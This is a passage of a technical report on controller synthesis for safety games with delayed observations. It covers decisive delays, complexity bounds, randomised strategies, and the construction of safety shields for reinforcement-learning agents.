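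The colouring argument uses the same idea, since in all three games the difficulty is staying consistent without remembering earlier choices. But delays are a much more restricted case of partial information, so hardness for partial information in general does not imply hardness for delays. Without a limit on memory, safety games with partial information are EXPTIME-complete, while those with a fixed delay can be solved in polynomial time. The colouring game shows that when memory is too short, games with delay are hard even if the delay is only one round.

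The problem's difficulty also depends on how the memory limit is written. Raju and colleagues note that if the limit is written in binary, a short number can allow as much memory as the player could ever need. The problem is then as hard as the one without a limit, which is EXPTIME-hard.

Bose, Ibsen-Jensen and Totzke find a different source of hardness in *Bounded-Memory Strategies in Partial-Information Games* (2024). In their game, which has no opponent, chance picks one of the n clauses of a formula, and the player then chooses the value of each variable without learning which clause was picked. If some assignment satisfies the formula, the player can win with certainty, and otherwise its chance of winning is at most 1 − 1/n. Even estimating the best achievable chance is therefore NP-hard. More memory would not help this player, because it receives the same signals in every play, whereas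 one remembered action removes the difficulty in the colouring game.

NP-complete problems can often be solved in practice because SAT solvers, which search for satisfying assignments of logical formulas, handle many large instances well. Amoussou-Guenou and colleagues translate the search for a memoryless strategy into such a formula. They use this to design movement rules for swarms of robots that cannot remember their past actions.

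Delayed safety games allow a simpler translation. One group of variables states which actions the strategy allows in each entry of its table. Another group states which combinations of observed state and latent actions the play can reach. The formula then requires four things:

- The play can reach every combination that an allowed opening may lead to.
- If the play can reach a combination and the strategy allows an action there, the play can also reach every combination that may follow.
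- No combination that the play can reach is unsafe or begins with an unavailable action.
- Every entry of the table allows at least one action.

Every satisfying assignment is a winning strategy with memory μ, and every such strategy gives a satisfying assignment. The solver can therefore find the strategies that the restricted algorithm misses, including both winning strategies in the game with x and y.

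The formula still has to track all δ latent actions, including those the controller forgets. In the example with 1,000 states and a memory of two actions, it needs about 125,000 variables for the strategy but 15.6 million for the combinations. The shorter memory saves space on the device that runs the controller, but the computer that designs the controller still has to account for the full delay.

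## How large a delay a controller can survive

A longer delay never helps the controller, so each game has at most one delay at which the controller goes from winning to losing. The original street has no such delay, and in the triangle game it is two rounds.

A delay is decisive for a game if a controller that wins under it wins under every delay. Every game has a decisive delay. If the controller loses under some delay, that delay is trivially decisive, because no controller wins under it. If the controller never loses, a delay of zero is decisive. An algorithm that tries one delay after another needs a bound on the smallest decisive delay for a graph of a given size to know when it can stop.

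### The cycle-length conjecture

Chen and colleagues argue that their incremental algorithm must eventually stabilize, because it only intersects the finitely many action sets of the strategy without delay. They also conjecture when this happens. The decisive delay they propose is the least common multiple of the lengths of all cycles in the graph, plus the length of the longest path without repeated states from the initial state into a cycle, plus the length of the longest such path from a cycle to an unsafe state.

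The idea is plausible. If the controller knows only that the play is somewhere on a loop of two rounds or a loop of three, the set of possible positions repeats every six rounds, so a longer delay adds no new uncertainty.

In the triangle game, the play can return to c1 in two rounds (through c2) or three (through c2 and c3), and the least common multiple of these lengths is 6. The initial state is on a cycle, and the unsafe state is one round away from a cycle, so the formula gives 6 + 0 + 1 = 7 rounds. This delay is decisive, since the controller already loses at a delay of two.

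### Games with lookahead

The answer to the general question came from delay games, an older model in which the delay benefits one of the players. Two players each produce an infinite sequence of letters, and a winning condition determines which pairs of sequences win for the output player. With a fixed lookahead of k, the input player reveals k + 1 letters before the output player chooses its first, and then the two take turns.

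More lookahead never hurts the output player, who can ignore the extra information. Fränzle and colleagues give an example in which both players choose numbers from 1 to 4, and the output player's first number must differ from the input player's first three. With a lookahead of one, the input player reveals two numbers, say 1 and 2. The output player must answer 3 or 4, and the input player wins by choosing that number as its third. With a lookahead of two, the output player sees all three numbers first and picks one that is missing.

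Hosch and Landweber introduced these games in 1972 and showed that an algorithm can decide whether some bounded lookahead lets the output player win, provided a finite automaton can check the winning condition. Forty years later, Holtmann, Kaiser and Thomas proved that a lookahead that keeps growing during play is no better than a fixed one. They also proved that if any lookahead is enough to win, then a lookahead doubly exponential in the size of the automaton is enough. In *How Much Lookahead is Needed to Win Infinite Games?* (2014), Klein and Zimmermann reduced this bound to a single exponential and showed that some games need that much.

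### Translating one model into the other

The controller in a delayed game is in the same position as the input player, since both must commit to moves before they see the opponent's replies. Fränzle and colleagues turn this observation into a theorem: the controller wins under a delay of δ rounds exactly when the input player wins the corresponding delay game with a lookahead of δ. The translation has three parts:

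1. **Letters.** The input player's letters are the controller's actions, and the output player's letters are the environment's moves. Together, the two sequences determine one play on the game graph.
2. **Winning condition.** The output player wins if this play reaches an unsafe state.
3. **Timing.** The input player chooses its letter for round i knowing the opponent's letters for rounds 0 to i − δ − 1. The controller chooses its action for round i after seeing the states up to round i − δ, which show the results of the same environment moves.

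A strategy for one player therefore works for the other. The output player sees δ moves that the environment cannot see, but, as in the queue game, this makes no difference to whether the controller can win. (The correspondence fails for the environment's own strategies and for randomised play.)

In the safety game corresponding to the four-number example, the environment names a number in the first round, and the controller must play that number in one of its first three actions. Under a delay of one round, the controller plays 1 and 2 before seeing the number, then plays the number if it is 3 or 4. Under a delay of two rounds, it chooses all three actions before seeing the number, so it may miss the number.

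Fränzle and colleagues also translate in the other direction, from delay games to game graphs. The graph is larger than the automaton by a factor equal to the number of input letters, because it has to store each input letter until the output player replies. With both translations, upper and lower bounds carry over from one model to the other.

Chen and colleagues wrote that swapping the players' roles does not turn one model into the other, because one of the players always has a winning strategy in a delay game, while a delayed game may have no winner. That is correct, but it concerns whether the environment can win. Swapping the roles is enough when the question is whether the controller can win.

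### Winning under every delay means winning blind

By the translation, the controller in a safety game wins under every delay exactly when it has a blind plan, a single infinite sequence of actions that is safe whatever the environment does. In the street example, "stop forever" is such a plan. Klein and Zimmermann prove the equivalent statement about delay games, and their argument also gives a decisive delay.

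Suppose that the controller wins under a delay of δ, and that the winning region contains m controller states. Its first δ + 1 actions cannot depend on any observation. For each round, consider the set of states in which the play could be if the controller takes these actions:

- In round 0, the set contains only the initial state.
- Each later set contains every state to which the environment can move from the previous set after the controller's action.
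- All the sets lie in the winning region, since otherwise the strategy could fail.

This gives δ + 2 sets, one for each of the rounds 0 to δ + 1. But m states have only 2^m − 1 non-empty subsets, so if δ is at least 2^m − 2, some set occurs twice. The controller can then repeat the actions between the two occurrences forever without needing an observation, so it wins under every delay.

A delay of 2^m − 2 rounds is therefore always decisive. For the triangle game, where m = 3, this is six rounds. Fränzle and colleagues state the bound as exponential in the size of the whole game.

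Deciding whether a safety game has a blind plan is PSPACE-complete. PSPACE is the class of problems solvable with memory polynomial in the size of the input, and a complete problem is at least as hard as every other problem in its class. The search for a plan is in this class because it can proceed one action at a time, storing only the current set of possible states and a step counter, each of which takes about m bits.

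The problem is this hard because it includes a known hard question about nondeterministic automata, which can have several next states for the same letter. The question is whether there is an infinite word on which the automaton cannot reach an accepting state. This becomes a game if the controller chooses the letters, the environment chooses among the next states, and accepting states are unsafe. A blind plan in this game is exactly such a word.

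Searching for a blind plan complements the incremental algorithm, which never reports a loss if the controller wins under every delay. Chen and colleagues' 14-state example, in which the controller won under every delay tested, is such a case or close to one. The incremental algorithm settles such a case only when the delay reaches the exponential bound, whereas finding a blind plan settles it at once.

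### A small game that needs an exponential delay

Klein and Zimmermann also describe a family of small games that the controller loses only under an exponentially long delay. In the safety-game version, the actions are the numbers 1 to n. The first action has no effect, and the environment then picks one of the numbers, j. From then on, the controller loses if it plays j twice without playing a larger number in between.

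Once the controller knows j, it can play some other number forever. But with a delay of δ rounds, it must choose its first δ actions after the environment picks j without knowing j, so those actions must be safe for every possible j.

To see how long it can hold out, give each number a bit. The bit is 1 if the controller has played the number and has not played a larger one since. Playing a number whose bit is 1 is unsafe, because the environment may have picked that number. Playing a number whose bit is 0 sets it to 1 and resets the bits of all smaller numbers to 0. With the largest number's bit on the left, the bits form a binary number that increases with every safe action. The controller makes it last longest by always playing the smallest number whose bit is 0, which adds exactly one. For n = 3, this gives the following sequence:

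| Action | 1 | 2 | 1 | 3 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bits for 3, 2, 1 afterwards | 001 | 010 | 011 | 100 | 101 | 110 | 111 |

After seven actions, all the bits are 1 and no action is safe. In general, with n numbers, the controller can take 2^n − 1 safe actions, so it wins if the delay is at most 2^n − 1 rounds and loses if it is longer. The graph needs only 2n + 2 controller states: a start state, an unsafe state, and, for each number, two states that record its bit. With ten numbers, the graph has 22 controller states, and the controller can survive a delay of at most 1,023 rounds.

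Klein and Zimmermann show that the large number of actions can be reduced to a constant if the players write the numbers in binary, which gives an automaton with on the order of n log n states. *Weak Muller Conditions Make Delay Games Hard* (2022) uses the same construction to prove an exponential lower bound for winning conditions that depend only on which states a play visits.

This game also refutes the exact formula in Chen and colleagues' conjecture. After the environment's pick, the play moves only between the two states for j, so every cycle lasts one or two rounds and the least common multiple of the cycle lengths is 2. The paths into and out of the cycles add at most four rounds, however one counts them, so the formula gives at most six rounds for every n. With n = 4, the controller wins under delays of six and 15 rounds but loses under a delay of 16.

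The formula fails because the controller's choices change the set of possible states. In this game, that set passes through exponentially many values, even though each play follows only very short cycles. The formula can also give a result that is far too large. A graph with ten controller states can have cycles of every length from one to ten rounds, whose least common multiple is 2,520, while the subset argument gives a decisive delay of at most 1,022 rounds.

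Fränzle and colleagues describe the conjecture more loosely, as the claim that some exponential delay is decisive, and they prove that claim. Their lower bound uses Klein and Zimmermann's game. A mistake in converting between moves and rounds makes their stated threshold about half the correct one, but the bound is still exponential.

### Other winning conditions

Fränzle and colleagues extend the translation to winning conditions that safety games cannot express. The table shows how hard it is to decide whether the controller wins under every delay, and how large a decisive delay may have to be.

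| Condition | What the controller must achieve | Winning under every delay | Decisive delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety | Never visit an unsafe state | PSPACE-complete | Exponential |
| Reachability | Visit a target state at least once | EXPTIME-complete | Exponential |
| Parity | Make the largest number that recurs forever an even one, where each state carries a number | EXPTIME-complete | Exponential |
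| LTL | Satisfy a formula of linear temporal logic, such as "every request eventually gets an answer" | 3EXPTIME-complete | Triply exponential |

EXPTIME contains the problems solvable in exponential time, and 3EXPTIME contains those solvable in time bounded by a tower of three exponentials. Parity conditions can express anything a finite automaton can check about an infinite play. The bounds on the delay are all tight in their order of growth, but the exponents differ. For an automaton with n states, the upper bound is on the order of 2^(n²) for reachability and 2^(n³) for parity.

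Reachability is harder than safety because the controller may be able to win under every delay even when no blind plan wins. Klein and Zimmermann give an example in which the environment first picks b or c. The controller may wait for any finite time before playing b or c, and the first one it plays must differ from the environment's pick. Under any delay, it can wait until it sees the pick and then play the other letter. A fixed sequence of actions fails because the environment may have picked whichever letter comes first in it. An algorithm for reachability therefore has to account for the controller's reactions.

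Klein and Zimmermann use this kind of waiting in their proof of EXPTIME-hardness. The controller writes out the configuration of a computing machine, meaning its complete memory contents, at each step. The environment chooses some of the machine's steps, and while the controller waits to learn of a choice, it copies the current configuration again. The controller cannot copy forever, because it wins only if the machine reaches an accepting state.

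The LTL results come from Klein and Zimmermann's *Prompt Delay* (2016). LTL games are exponentially harder to solve with lookahead than without it. The bounds are large mainly because a short formula can describe a very large automaton.

The easy cases are games in which every play has a winner after a bounded number of rounds. For these, a linear lookahead is enough, and deciding whether the output player wins with some lookahead is co-NP-complete. Deciding whether the controller wins under every delay is therefore NP-complete. For context-free winning conditions, which can compare unbounded counts, it is undecidable whether the output player wins with some lookahead.

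### One fixed delay

An engineer usually knows the delay δ and wants to know whether the controller can win under it. The difficulty of deciding this depends on how δ is written in the input, because an algorithm's running time is measured against the input's length. A delay of a million takes a million symbols in unary but only 20 digits in binary.

The queue game gives an exponential-time algorithm when δ is written in unary. If δ is in binary, the queue can be exponentially longer than the input, so the same method takes doubly exponential time. Fränzle and colleagues prove that the binary problem is PSPACE-hard for safety games, because one can test every delay at once by setting δ to an exponential value known to be decisive. They leave the gap between the two bounds open and note that closing it would also answer the corresponding question about delay games.

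A change to Klein and Zimmermann's machine game raises the lower bound for safety games to exponential time, even if δ is in unary. Suppose that each configuration takes B symbols, including a separator, and set the delay to B rounds. The game then works as follows:

- The controller writes each configuration twice and announces its own choices of step. The environment makes its choice at the start of the first copy, so the controller sees it in time for the next configuration.
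- At any symbol, the environment can call a test. The test checks whether the symbol B rounds later follows correctly from this symbol and its neighbours. The controller learns about the test only after it has written the later symbol.
- The controller loses if it starts from the wrong configuration, fails a test, or writes a rejecting state.

Since the controller can't tell in time whether a test is under way, it must write every symbol correctly. If the machine always halts, the controller therefore wins exactly when the machine accepts. The graph is small because its states record only a few symbols, the latest choices and a position. Machines of this kind with polynomial memory can solve every problem in EXPTIME, so the safety problem is EXPTIME-complete when the delay is written in unary. When the delay is written in binary, the problem's complexity lies between exponential and doubly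 exponential time.

A designer may also want to know the largest delay the controller can survive. Trying every lookahead up to the exponential bound takes doubly exponential time. *Approximating the Minimal Lookahead Needed to Win Infinite Games* (Zimmermann, 2020) gives an exponential-time algorithm that finds the smallest winning lookahead to within a factor of two. The algorithm groups the input player's letters into blocks of length k and treats two blocks as equal if they have the same effect on the automaton. The queue is so large because it stores the letters themselves, which this algorithm never has to do.

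If k is the smallest block length for which the output player wins the simplified game, the smallest winning lookahead is between k and 2k − 1. The largest delay the controller can survive is one less than this lookahead, so it is between k − 1 and 2k − 2. For k = 50, for example, the controller can survive a delay of 49 rounds but not one of 99.

In continuous time, limiting the length of the delay does not make the problem decidable. Larsen and Zimmermann prove undecidability with a single delay of one time unit, a single clock and no environment moves. The controller can schedule any number of actions within that unit, so the numbers of pending actions of two kinds can serve as two counters. Each action goes back into the queue when it takes effect, which preserves the counts. If the queue is limited, their algorithm runs in doubly exponential time, and the known lower bound is exponential.

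### Memory for the player with lookahead

*Finite-state Strategies in Delay Games* studies how much memory the output player needs and compares two kinds of finite machine. One kind reads the input player's letters one at a time and must store the whole lookahead in its states. The other plays a version of the game in which both players move in blocks of d letters and the input player is one block ahead. Its states summarise only the earlier history, and a separate output rule reads the two most recent blocks directly.

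The difference is clearest when the output player only has to copy the input player's bits. With a lookahead of d bits, a machine of the first kind needs at least 2^d states, while a machine that works in blocks needs only one because its output rule can copy the older block. For parity conditions, the upper bounds on the number of states are doubly exponential for the first kind and exponential for machines that work in blocks.

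Part of this saving comes from moving complexity into the output rule, which may need an entry for every pair of blocks. In the game with the numbers 1 to n, a full table of the rule is doubly exponential in n. Replacing the table with a small machine that reads the blocks letter by letter can reduce the size to a single exponential.

These results do not transfer to the controller. They concern the output player, which corresponds to the environment in a delayed game, and they rely on a lookahead that the environment doesn't have. The controller corresponds to the input player, so it has no lookahead to store.

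The blind plans limit the controller's memory only if it can win a safety game under every delay. It can then follow a plan with at most 2^m − 1 steps before repeating, and a machine with that many memory states works for any delay. Such a controller may be much more cautious than necessary. In the street example, it would keep the car stationary even with no delay and a clear road.

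## Games that neither side surely wins

Ordinary safety games are determined, meaning that either the controller or the environment has a winning strategy. But in many delayed games, neither side has a winning strategy.

### The guessing game

In a simple example from Chen and colleagues, the environment shows heads or tails in every round, and the controller's next action must repeat it. The controller loses at its first mistake. Without a delay, it wins by copying what it sees.

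With a delay of one round or more, the controller must choose each answer before it sees the coin. Whatever rule it follows, the environment may happen to show the other side, so the controller has no winning strategy.

The environment has no surely winning strategy either, because it cannot see the latent actions when it chooses each coin. For any fixed rule it follows, some sequence of actions matches every coin, and the controller might play that sequence by luck.

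This is consistent with the queue reduction, even though the queue game is determined. The environment wins the queue game by looking at the latent action and showing the opposite side, but in the delayed game it cannot see the queue. If the controller loses the queue game, each of its strategies in the delayed game fails against some sequence of environment moves, but the sequence may depend on the strategy.

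Since a delay does not change the environment's strategies, the environment surely wins the delayed game exactly when it wins the game without a delay, as Fränzle and colleagues point out. This leaves three cases:

| Initial state | Delay | Who surely wins |
|---|---|---|
| Outside the winning region | Any | The environment |
| In the winning region | Up to the longest the controller can survive | The controller |
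| In the winning region | Longer than that | Neither |

Neither side surely wins the triangle game when the delay is two rounds or more, or the busier street when the delay is one round or more.

### Winning with random choices

So far, a winning strategy has had to succeed in every play. We can ask for less if the players may choose at random. A randomised strategy for the controller consists of a probability distribution over opening sequences and a rule that assigns a distribution over actions to every history the controller may have seen. The environment can also randomise its moves. There are now three ways for a controller strategy to win:

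- It wins **surely** if every play that can arise from it avoids the unsafe set U.
- It wins **almost surely** if the play avoids U with probability 1 against every environment strategy.
- It wins **with probability θ** if the play avoids U with probability at least θ against every environment strategy.

Winning surely and winning almost surely differ because an event with probability 0 can still be possible. For example, a fair coin tossed forever could land heads every time.

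The controller's best winning probability is the highest θ that it can guarantee or get arbitrarily close to. Gimbert, Renault and colleagues (2014), in *On Values of Repeated Games with Signals*, prove a general theorem which implies that the environment can hold the controller down to this same number, or arbitrarily close to it. Their proof stops the game after n rounds, which gives a finite game with a well-defined value, and then lets n grow. This works because a visit to U cannot be undone. For conditions on long-run behavior, they describe a game with no value, in which one player can guarantee a payoff of only −1/2 but the other cannot hold that player below 1/2.

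### Why almost sure safety is sure safety

If a controller has no surely winning strategy in a safety game, it can't win almost surely by randomising. Suppose a randomised strategy does not win surely. Then some play that can arise from it reaches U after finitely many rounds. The controller makes finitely many random choices before then, each with positive probability, so it makes all of them with some probability p > 0. If the environment makes the same moves as in that play, the controller fails with probability at least p, so the strategy does not win almost surely.

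If a randomised strategy wins surely, the controller can replace each random choice with any one action that had positive probability and still win surely. Chatterjee and colleagues use this argument to show that deterministic strategies are enough for winning surely. So in a safety game, the controller can win almost surely only if it can win surely with a deterministic strategy.

*Determinacy and Decidability of Reachability Games with Partial Observation on Both Sides* (Bertrand, Genest and Gimbert, 2008) proves a stronger result for a large class of games that includes delayed safety games. If the controller cannot win surely, an environment that picks every move at random, without knowing anything about the controller, reaches U with positive probability whatever the controller does.

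The queue game gives a lower bound on this probability. Suppose the environment can force a visit to U in that game within N of its own moves and never has more than k moves to choose from. Every deterministic controller strategy then fails against at least one sequence of N moves, and a random environment plays that sequence with probability at least 1/k^N. A randomised strategy is equivalent to a random choice among deterministic ones, so the same bound applies. The controller's best winning probability is therefore at most 1 − 1/k^N. This bound can be very close to 1, because N can grow exponentially with the delay.

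In some games, a random environment wins almost surely. This happens whenever the incremental algorithm finds no safe action for any pair of observed state and latent actions. The controller then has at least some fixed positive chance of losing in every stretch of N moves, so its chance of surviving forever is zero.

The triangle game with a delay of two rounds is an example. Suppose the environment tosses a fair coin whenever it has a choice. If the controller starts with a, its only safe continuation is a and then b. The play is then in c3 with probability 1/2 and in c1 or c2 with probability 1/4 each. The controller's best fourth action is b, which fails only in c2, so the controller survives with probability 3/4. It can never permanently avoid this kind of risk, and it eventually fails.

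### What randomness can achieve

Randomness can improve the controller's chances of winning, though it cannot make a win certain. Fränzle and colleagues give the example of a safety game with a single hidden coin. The controller's first action has no effect. The environment then chooses heads or tails, and wins if the controller's second action matches that choice. Without a delay, the controller sees the choice and wins by playing the opposite.

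With any delay, the controller must choose its second action before it sees the environment's choice. The environment can beat any deterministic strategy by choosing the side that the strategy plays. If the controller tosses a fair coin instead, it wins with probability 1/2 whatever the environment does. It can't guarantee a higher probability, because the environment can also toss a fair coin.

Fränzle and colleagues also consider games with more guesses. The table gives the controller's best probability of winning each game under any positive delay. The first row is Chen and colleagues' guessing game.

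| What the controller must do | Winning condition | Best winning probability |
|---|---|---|
| Win every guess, forever | Safety | 0 |
| Win three guesses out of three | Safety | 1/8 |
| Win a single guess | Safety | 1/2 |
| Win at least one guess out of three | Reachability or safety | 7/8 |
| Win at least one guess, with unlimited attempts | Reachability | 1 |

The game with a winning probability of 7/8 can be treated as either a reachability game or a safety game because it ends after three guesses. The goal can be to reach a correct guess or to avoid the state that follows three wrong ones. As a safety game, it meets the bound above exactly, with k = 2 and N = 3.

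In the last game, the controller wins almost surely by tossing a coin in every round, but it doesn't win surely, because every guess could be wrong. This is possible only because the winning condition is reachability. An infinite run of wrong guesses loses, but no finite part of it does, so the argument for safety games doesn't apply. Fränzle and colleagues label their diagram of the possible cases as covering safety games, but no safety game can be won almost surely without also being won surely.

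The input player, the controller's counterpart in the corresponding delay game, surely loses all five games. The output player sees each guess in advance and can always make it wrong. Randomness does not help the input player, because it has to reveal its random choices too. The input player therefore surely loses the delay game whether the controller's best winning probability is 7/8 or 0.

### Every rational probability

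Fränzle and colleagues show that for every rational number θ between 0 and 1, there is a game in which the controller's best winning probability is θ. In the game for θ = n/m with n < m, each player picks a number from 0 to m − 1. The controller wins if the sum of the two numbers leaves a remainder smaller than n when divided by m.

If the controller picks its number uniformly at random, every remainder is equally likely whatever the environment picks, so the controller wins with probability n/m. The environment can prevent the controller from doing better by also picking uniformly. For θ = 2/3, for example, the players choose from 0, 1 and 2, and the controller loses only if the remainder is 2.

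As printed, the construction has the controller pick a number first. Under the paper's definition of strategies, the environment sees that number before picking its own, so the environment can always win. The proof works if the environment picks first and the delay hides its number from the controller.

Fränzle and colleagues state the result for ω-regular winning conditions, which are those that parity games can express. It also holds for safety, because the game ends once both players have picked and one can mark the losing outcomes as unsafe.

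### A positive chance with no guaranteed minimum

In *Qualitative Determinacy and Decidability of Stochastic Games with Signals*, Bertrand and colleagues prove that every game in their class falls into one of three cases. In this report's terms, the controller wins surely, the environment wins almost surely, or each side has a strategy that wins with positive probability against every opposing strategy. They also show that finite memory is enough for these strategies, although some need a doubly exponential number of memory states.

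A positive probability can still be arbitrarily small. *Stopping Criteria for Value Iteration on Concurrent Stochastic Reachability and Safety Games* (Grobelna, Křetínský and Weininger, 2025) discusses a game that shows this. One player is hiding and wants to run home without being hit by the other, who has a single snowball. In each round, they decide at the same time whether to run and whether to throw. A throw hits only if the first player is running, and after a miss the first player can run home safely.

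This is also a safety game with a delay of one round. The environment is the runner, and the game enters the unsafe state when the runner reaches home. Without a delay, the controller waits until it sees the runner and then throws.

With the delay, the environment can run with a small probability ε in each round. A throw then hits with probability at most ε, and if the controller never throws, the runner almost surely gets home. Since ε can be arbitrarily small, the controller cannot guarantee any positive probability of winning.

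Even so, the environment cannot win almost surely. The controller can toss a coin at the start to choose between never throwing and throwing with probability 1/2 in each round until the snowball is gone. If the environment waits for a throw before it runs, the controller may never throw. If the environment might run earlier, the controller may throw in that same round. Every environment strategy therefore fails with positive probability.

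### What this means for synthesis

When a synthesis algorithm reports that no winning strategy exists, failure is possible but may not be certain. If the initial state lies outside the winning region, the environment can force a failure. Otherwise, the controller's best winning probability could be anything from 0 to just below 1, and the algorithm's output does not include that probability.

A designer who can accept some risk could calculate this probability. Existing methods apply when the delay is one round, because the controller chooses its next action while the environment chooses its next move, and neither sees the other's choice. The delayed game is therefore a simultaneous-move game whose states are pairs of an observed state and a latent action. According to Grobelna and colleagues, the safety player in such a game has an optimal randomised strategy that needs no further memory,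 while the opponent may only be able to get arbitrarily close to its best result.

The usual method, value iteration, improves an estimate for each state step by step. Implementations often stop when the estimate hardly changes, even though it may still be far from the true value. Grobelna and colleagues compute lower and upper bounds together and stop when they are close enough. This is the first correct stopping rule of this kind for games with simultaneous moves, after two published attempts that were wrong. In the worst case, value iteration still needs a doubly exponential number of steps. With longer delays, the environment also lacks information because it cannot see the queued actions, so the method no longer applies directly.

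These probabilities are guaranteed against every environment strategy, without a statistical model of the environment, provided the environment cannot predict the controller's random choices. In the game with one coin, a controller with a predictable random number generator does no better than a deterministic one. Cano Córdoba treats shields with probabilistic guarantees separately from delays, using models in which the environment's behaviour has known probabilities.

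## Turning a delayed game into a shield

A winning strategy keeps the controller safe, but a controller usually also has a task, such as driving to a destination. A machine-learning agent may perform this task well but without a guarantee of safety. A shield provides that guarantee by running alongside the agent and preventing it from taking unsafe actions. The agent and the shield together act as the controller.

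### From traffic lights to learning agents

Bloem, Könighofer and colleagues (2015), in *Shield Synthesis*, introduced shields for hardware designs that are too complex to verify. Their example is a controller for the traffic lights where a highway crosses a farm road. The controller may take account of traffic, pedestrians and even the weather, but only three rules are critical:

- The two roads never have a green light at the same time.
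- Both lights are red when an emergency vehicle approaches.
- Green never passes from one road to the other without both lights being red in between.

A shield can enforce these rules without knowing how the design works, because it only checks each output and changes those that break a rule. Bloem and colleagues require correctness, which means the combined system always obeys the rules, and minimum interference, which means the shield changes outputs only when necessary and as little as possible. The second requirement is needed because a shield that kept both lights red forever would be correct but would let no one cross.

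The third rule is the hardest to enforce because it depends on the previous output. Suppose the farm road has green and the design then turns both lights green. The shield can keep green for the farm road only, or turn both lights red, but it cannot determine which of these the design should have output. It therefore tracks both possibilities and counts a second error only if the next output fits neither. After an error, the shield may deviate from the design for at most k steps in a row. If a second error occurs during this recovery, the shield still enforces the rules but no longer limits its changes.

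Earlier methods halted a faulty program or held back its actions until they proved harmless. Bloem and colleagues could not use these methods because hardware has to produce an output at every step. A shield with delayed observations must also decide immediately, even though its information is old.

Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues (2017), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding*, applied the idea to agents that learn by trial and error. Such an agent may try dangerous actions during training as well as afterwards. The shield can go in either of two places:

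- A **pre-shield** comes before the agent and gives it a set of safe actions to choose from.
- A **post-shield** comes after the agent and replaces its chosen action if that action is unsafe.

Alshiekh and colleagues compute the shield in advance by solving a safety game built from the safety rules and a simplified model of the environment. The model can omit anything irrelevant to safety, but it must allow everything the real environment might do. The shield deals only with the agent's actions, so the agent's internal workings don't matter.

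### Reading a shield off a strategy

The maximally permissive strategy contains everything a shield needs. In the street game without a delay, it gives the following shields:

| State | Pre-shield offers | Post-shield replaces |
|---|---|---|
| Clear | slow, stop | fast with slow or stop |
| Ready | stop | fast or slow with stop |

The pre-shield is the strategy itself. The post-shield also needs a rule for choosing a replacement when several actions are safe, as in Clear.

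Both shields block fast driving in Clear because it could lead to Rushed, which is outside the winning region, even though it cannot cause a collision in that round. Alshiekh and colleagues give the example of a car that is heading for a cliff and has to brake long before it reaches the edge.

A shield based on a less permissive strategy would also be safe, but it would interfere more. For example, if it allowed only stopping, it would needlessly prevent the car from driving slowly in Clear. A shield that blocked less than the maximally permissive strategy would let the agent leave the winning region.

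Under Cano Córdoba's notion of minimal correctness, a safe shield should interfere only where every other safe shield would too. A pre-shield interferes when it withholds an action the agent might otherwise have taken, and a post-shield interferes when it changes an action.

The shields from the maximally permissive strategy meet this definition. Suppose another safe shield allows an action that the strategy forbids. An agent using that shield could take the action and stay safe whatever the environment did, so it would be following a winning strategy that includes the action. But the maximally permissive strategy already includes every action that any winning strategy allows, so no such shield exists.

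The argument applies only to situations that can arise under the other shield. A shield that never lets the car reach Rushed could allow any action there and still be safe. Cano Córdoba's formal definition compares shields in all situations, including unreachable ones, so the theorem holds only with this restriction.

A minimally correct shield never interferes with an agent that is already safe, because such an agent could be used to build a safe shield that never interferes with it. Minimally correct post-shields can differ only in their replacement actions, and there is only one minimally correct pre-shield.

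Cano Córdoba also corrects an earlier definition, under which a shield should not interfere with any play that stays safe. A car that drives fast in Clear and happens to meet no pedestrian stays safe only by luck. The shield still has to block the action because it cannot predict how the environment will move.

For requirements other than safety, a minimally correct shield may not exist. The courier robot, which has no maximally permissive strategy, is an example. Any correct shield has to set a deadline for leaving, and it would interfere unnecessarily with a robot that would have left one round after the deadline.

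### Adding the delay

With full memory, the construction works in much the same way under a delay of δ rounds. The incremental algorithm supplies the set of allowed actions, P_δ(s; a₁ … a_δ), for each observed state and list of latent actions. The shield stores these sets in a table and keeps a register of the last δ actions. After the opening, each round proceeds as follows:

1. The shield receives the state from δ rounds ago and looks up the set for this state and the actions in the register.
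2. A pre-shield gives the set to the agent, which chooses an action from it. A post-shield receives the agent's proposed action, passes it on if it is in the set, and otherwise replaces it with one that is.
3. The shield adds the final action to the register and removes the oldest one.

The register must contain the actions the system carries out, not the ones the agent proposed. Otherwise, the shield would look up the wrong set after its first correction.

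During the first δ rounds, the shield has no state to look up. It allows an action if this action and the ones before it form the beginning of a valid opening sequence.

The triangle game shows how a delay can increase interference. Without a delay, the agent has a free choice whenever it is in c1. With a delay of one round, every usable entry in the table contains only one action. The agent can choose between a and b in the opening, but the shield determines every action after that.

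Cano Córdoba's theorem covers this case. If the controller can win under a delay of δ with full memory, then the pre-shield described above is minimally correct. So is the post-shield, whichever allowed actions it uses as replacements. The proof is the same as before, applied to the queue game. (With a shorter memory, a minimally correct shield may not exist.)

This shield interferes the least among shields with equally old information. In the street game with a delay of one round, it allows slow driving only at the start of the game, even if the road stays clear. A shield that saw the current state would let the car keep driving slowly. If an agent has faster sensors than its shield, the shield may therefore block actions that those sensors show to be safe.

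### Choosing the replacement

Every action in the set is safe, so the choice of replacement affects only how the play continues. Cano Córdoba and colleagues try to choose a replacement that makes further interference unlikely. They give each state a score, but the shield cannot tell exactly which state an action will lead to. It therefore compares averages:

1. Starting from the observed state, follow the latent actions with every possible sequence of environment moves. This gives the possible current states.
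2. For each allowed action, find the states that can follow when the controller takes this action and the environment replies.
3. Average the scores of these states, counting a state once for every path that leads to it.
4. Use the action with the highest average.

The formula in Cano Córdoba's thesis stops after δ rounds, before the new action has taken effect. The worked example in the thesis correctly continues for one more round.

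The thesis uses two scores. One is the **controllability value** of a state, which is the largest delay under which the controller can still keep it safe. More precisely, it is the largest d for which some list of d latent actions leaves the controller with an allowed action when it observes this state. A state outside the winning region has the value −1. Since the value can be very large or unlimited, the computation stops at a chosen cutoff.

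The **robustness value**, also used in the bound on memory, is the smallest number of rounds in which play can leave the winning region. Cano Córdoba and colleagues defined it slightly differently in their earlier paper, as the distance to an unsafe state.

The following values show how the scores differ:

| State | Controllability | Robustness |
|---|---|---|
| Clear, original street | unlimited | 1 |
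| Clear, busier street | 0 | 1 |
| c1, triangle game | 1 | 2 |
| c2, triangle game | 1 | 1 |

On the original street, the car can stop forever, so no delay is too long. The robustness of Clear is still 1 because the car can also drive fast.

A high controllability value is meant to reduce interference caused by delays. It also helps when the delay varies and an agent can benefit from early information. A high robustness value is meant to keep the play away from danger in general.

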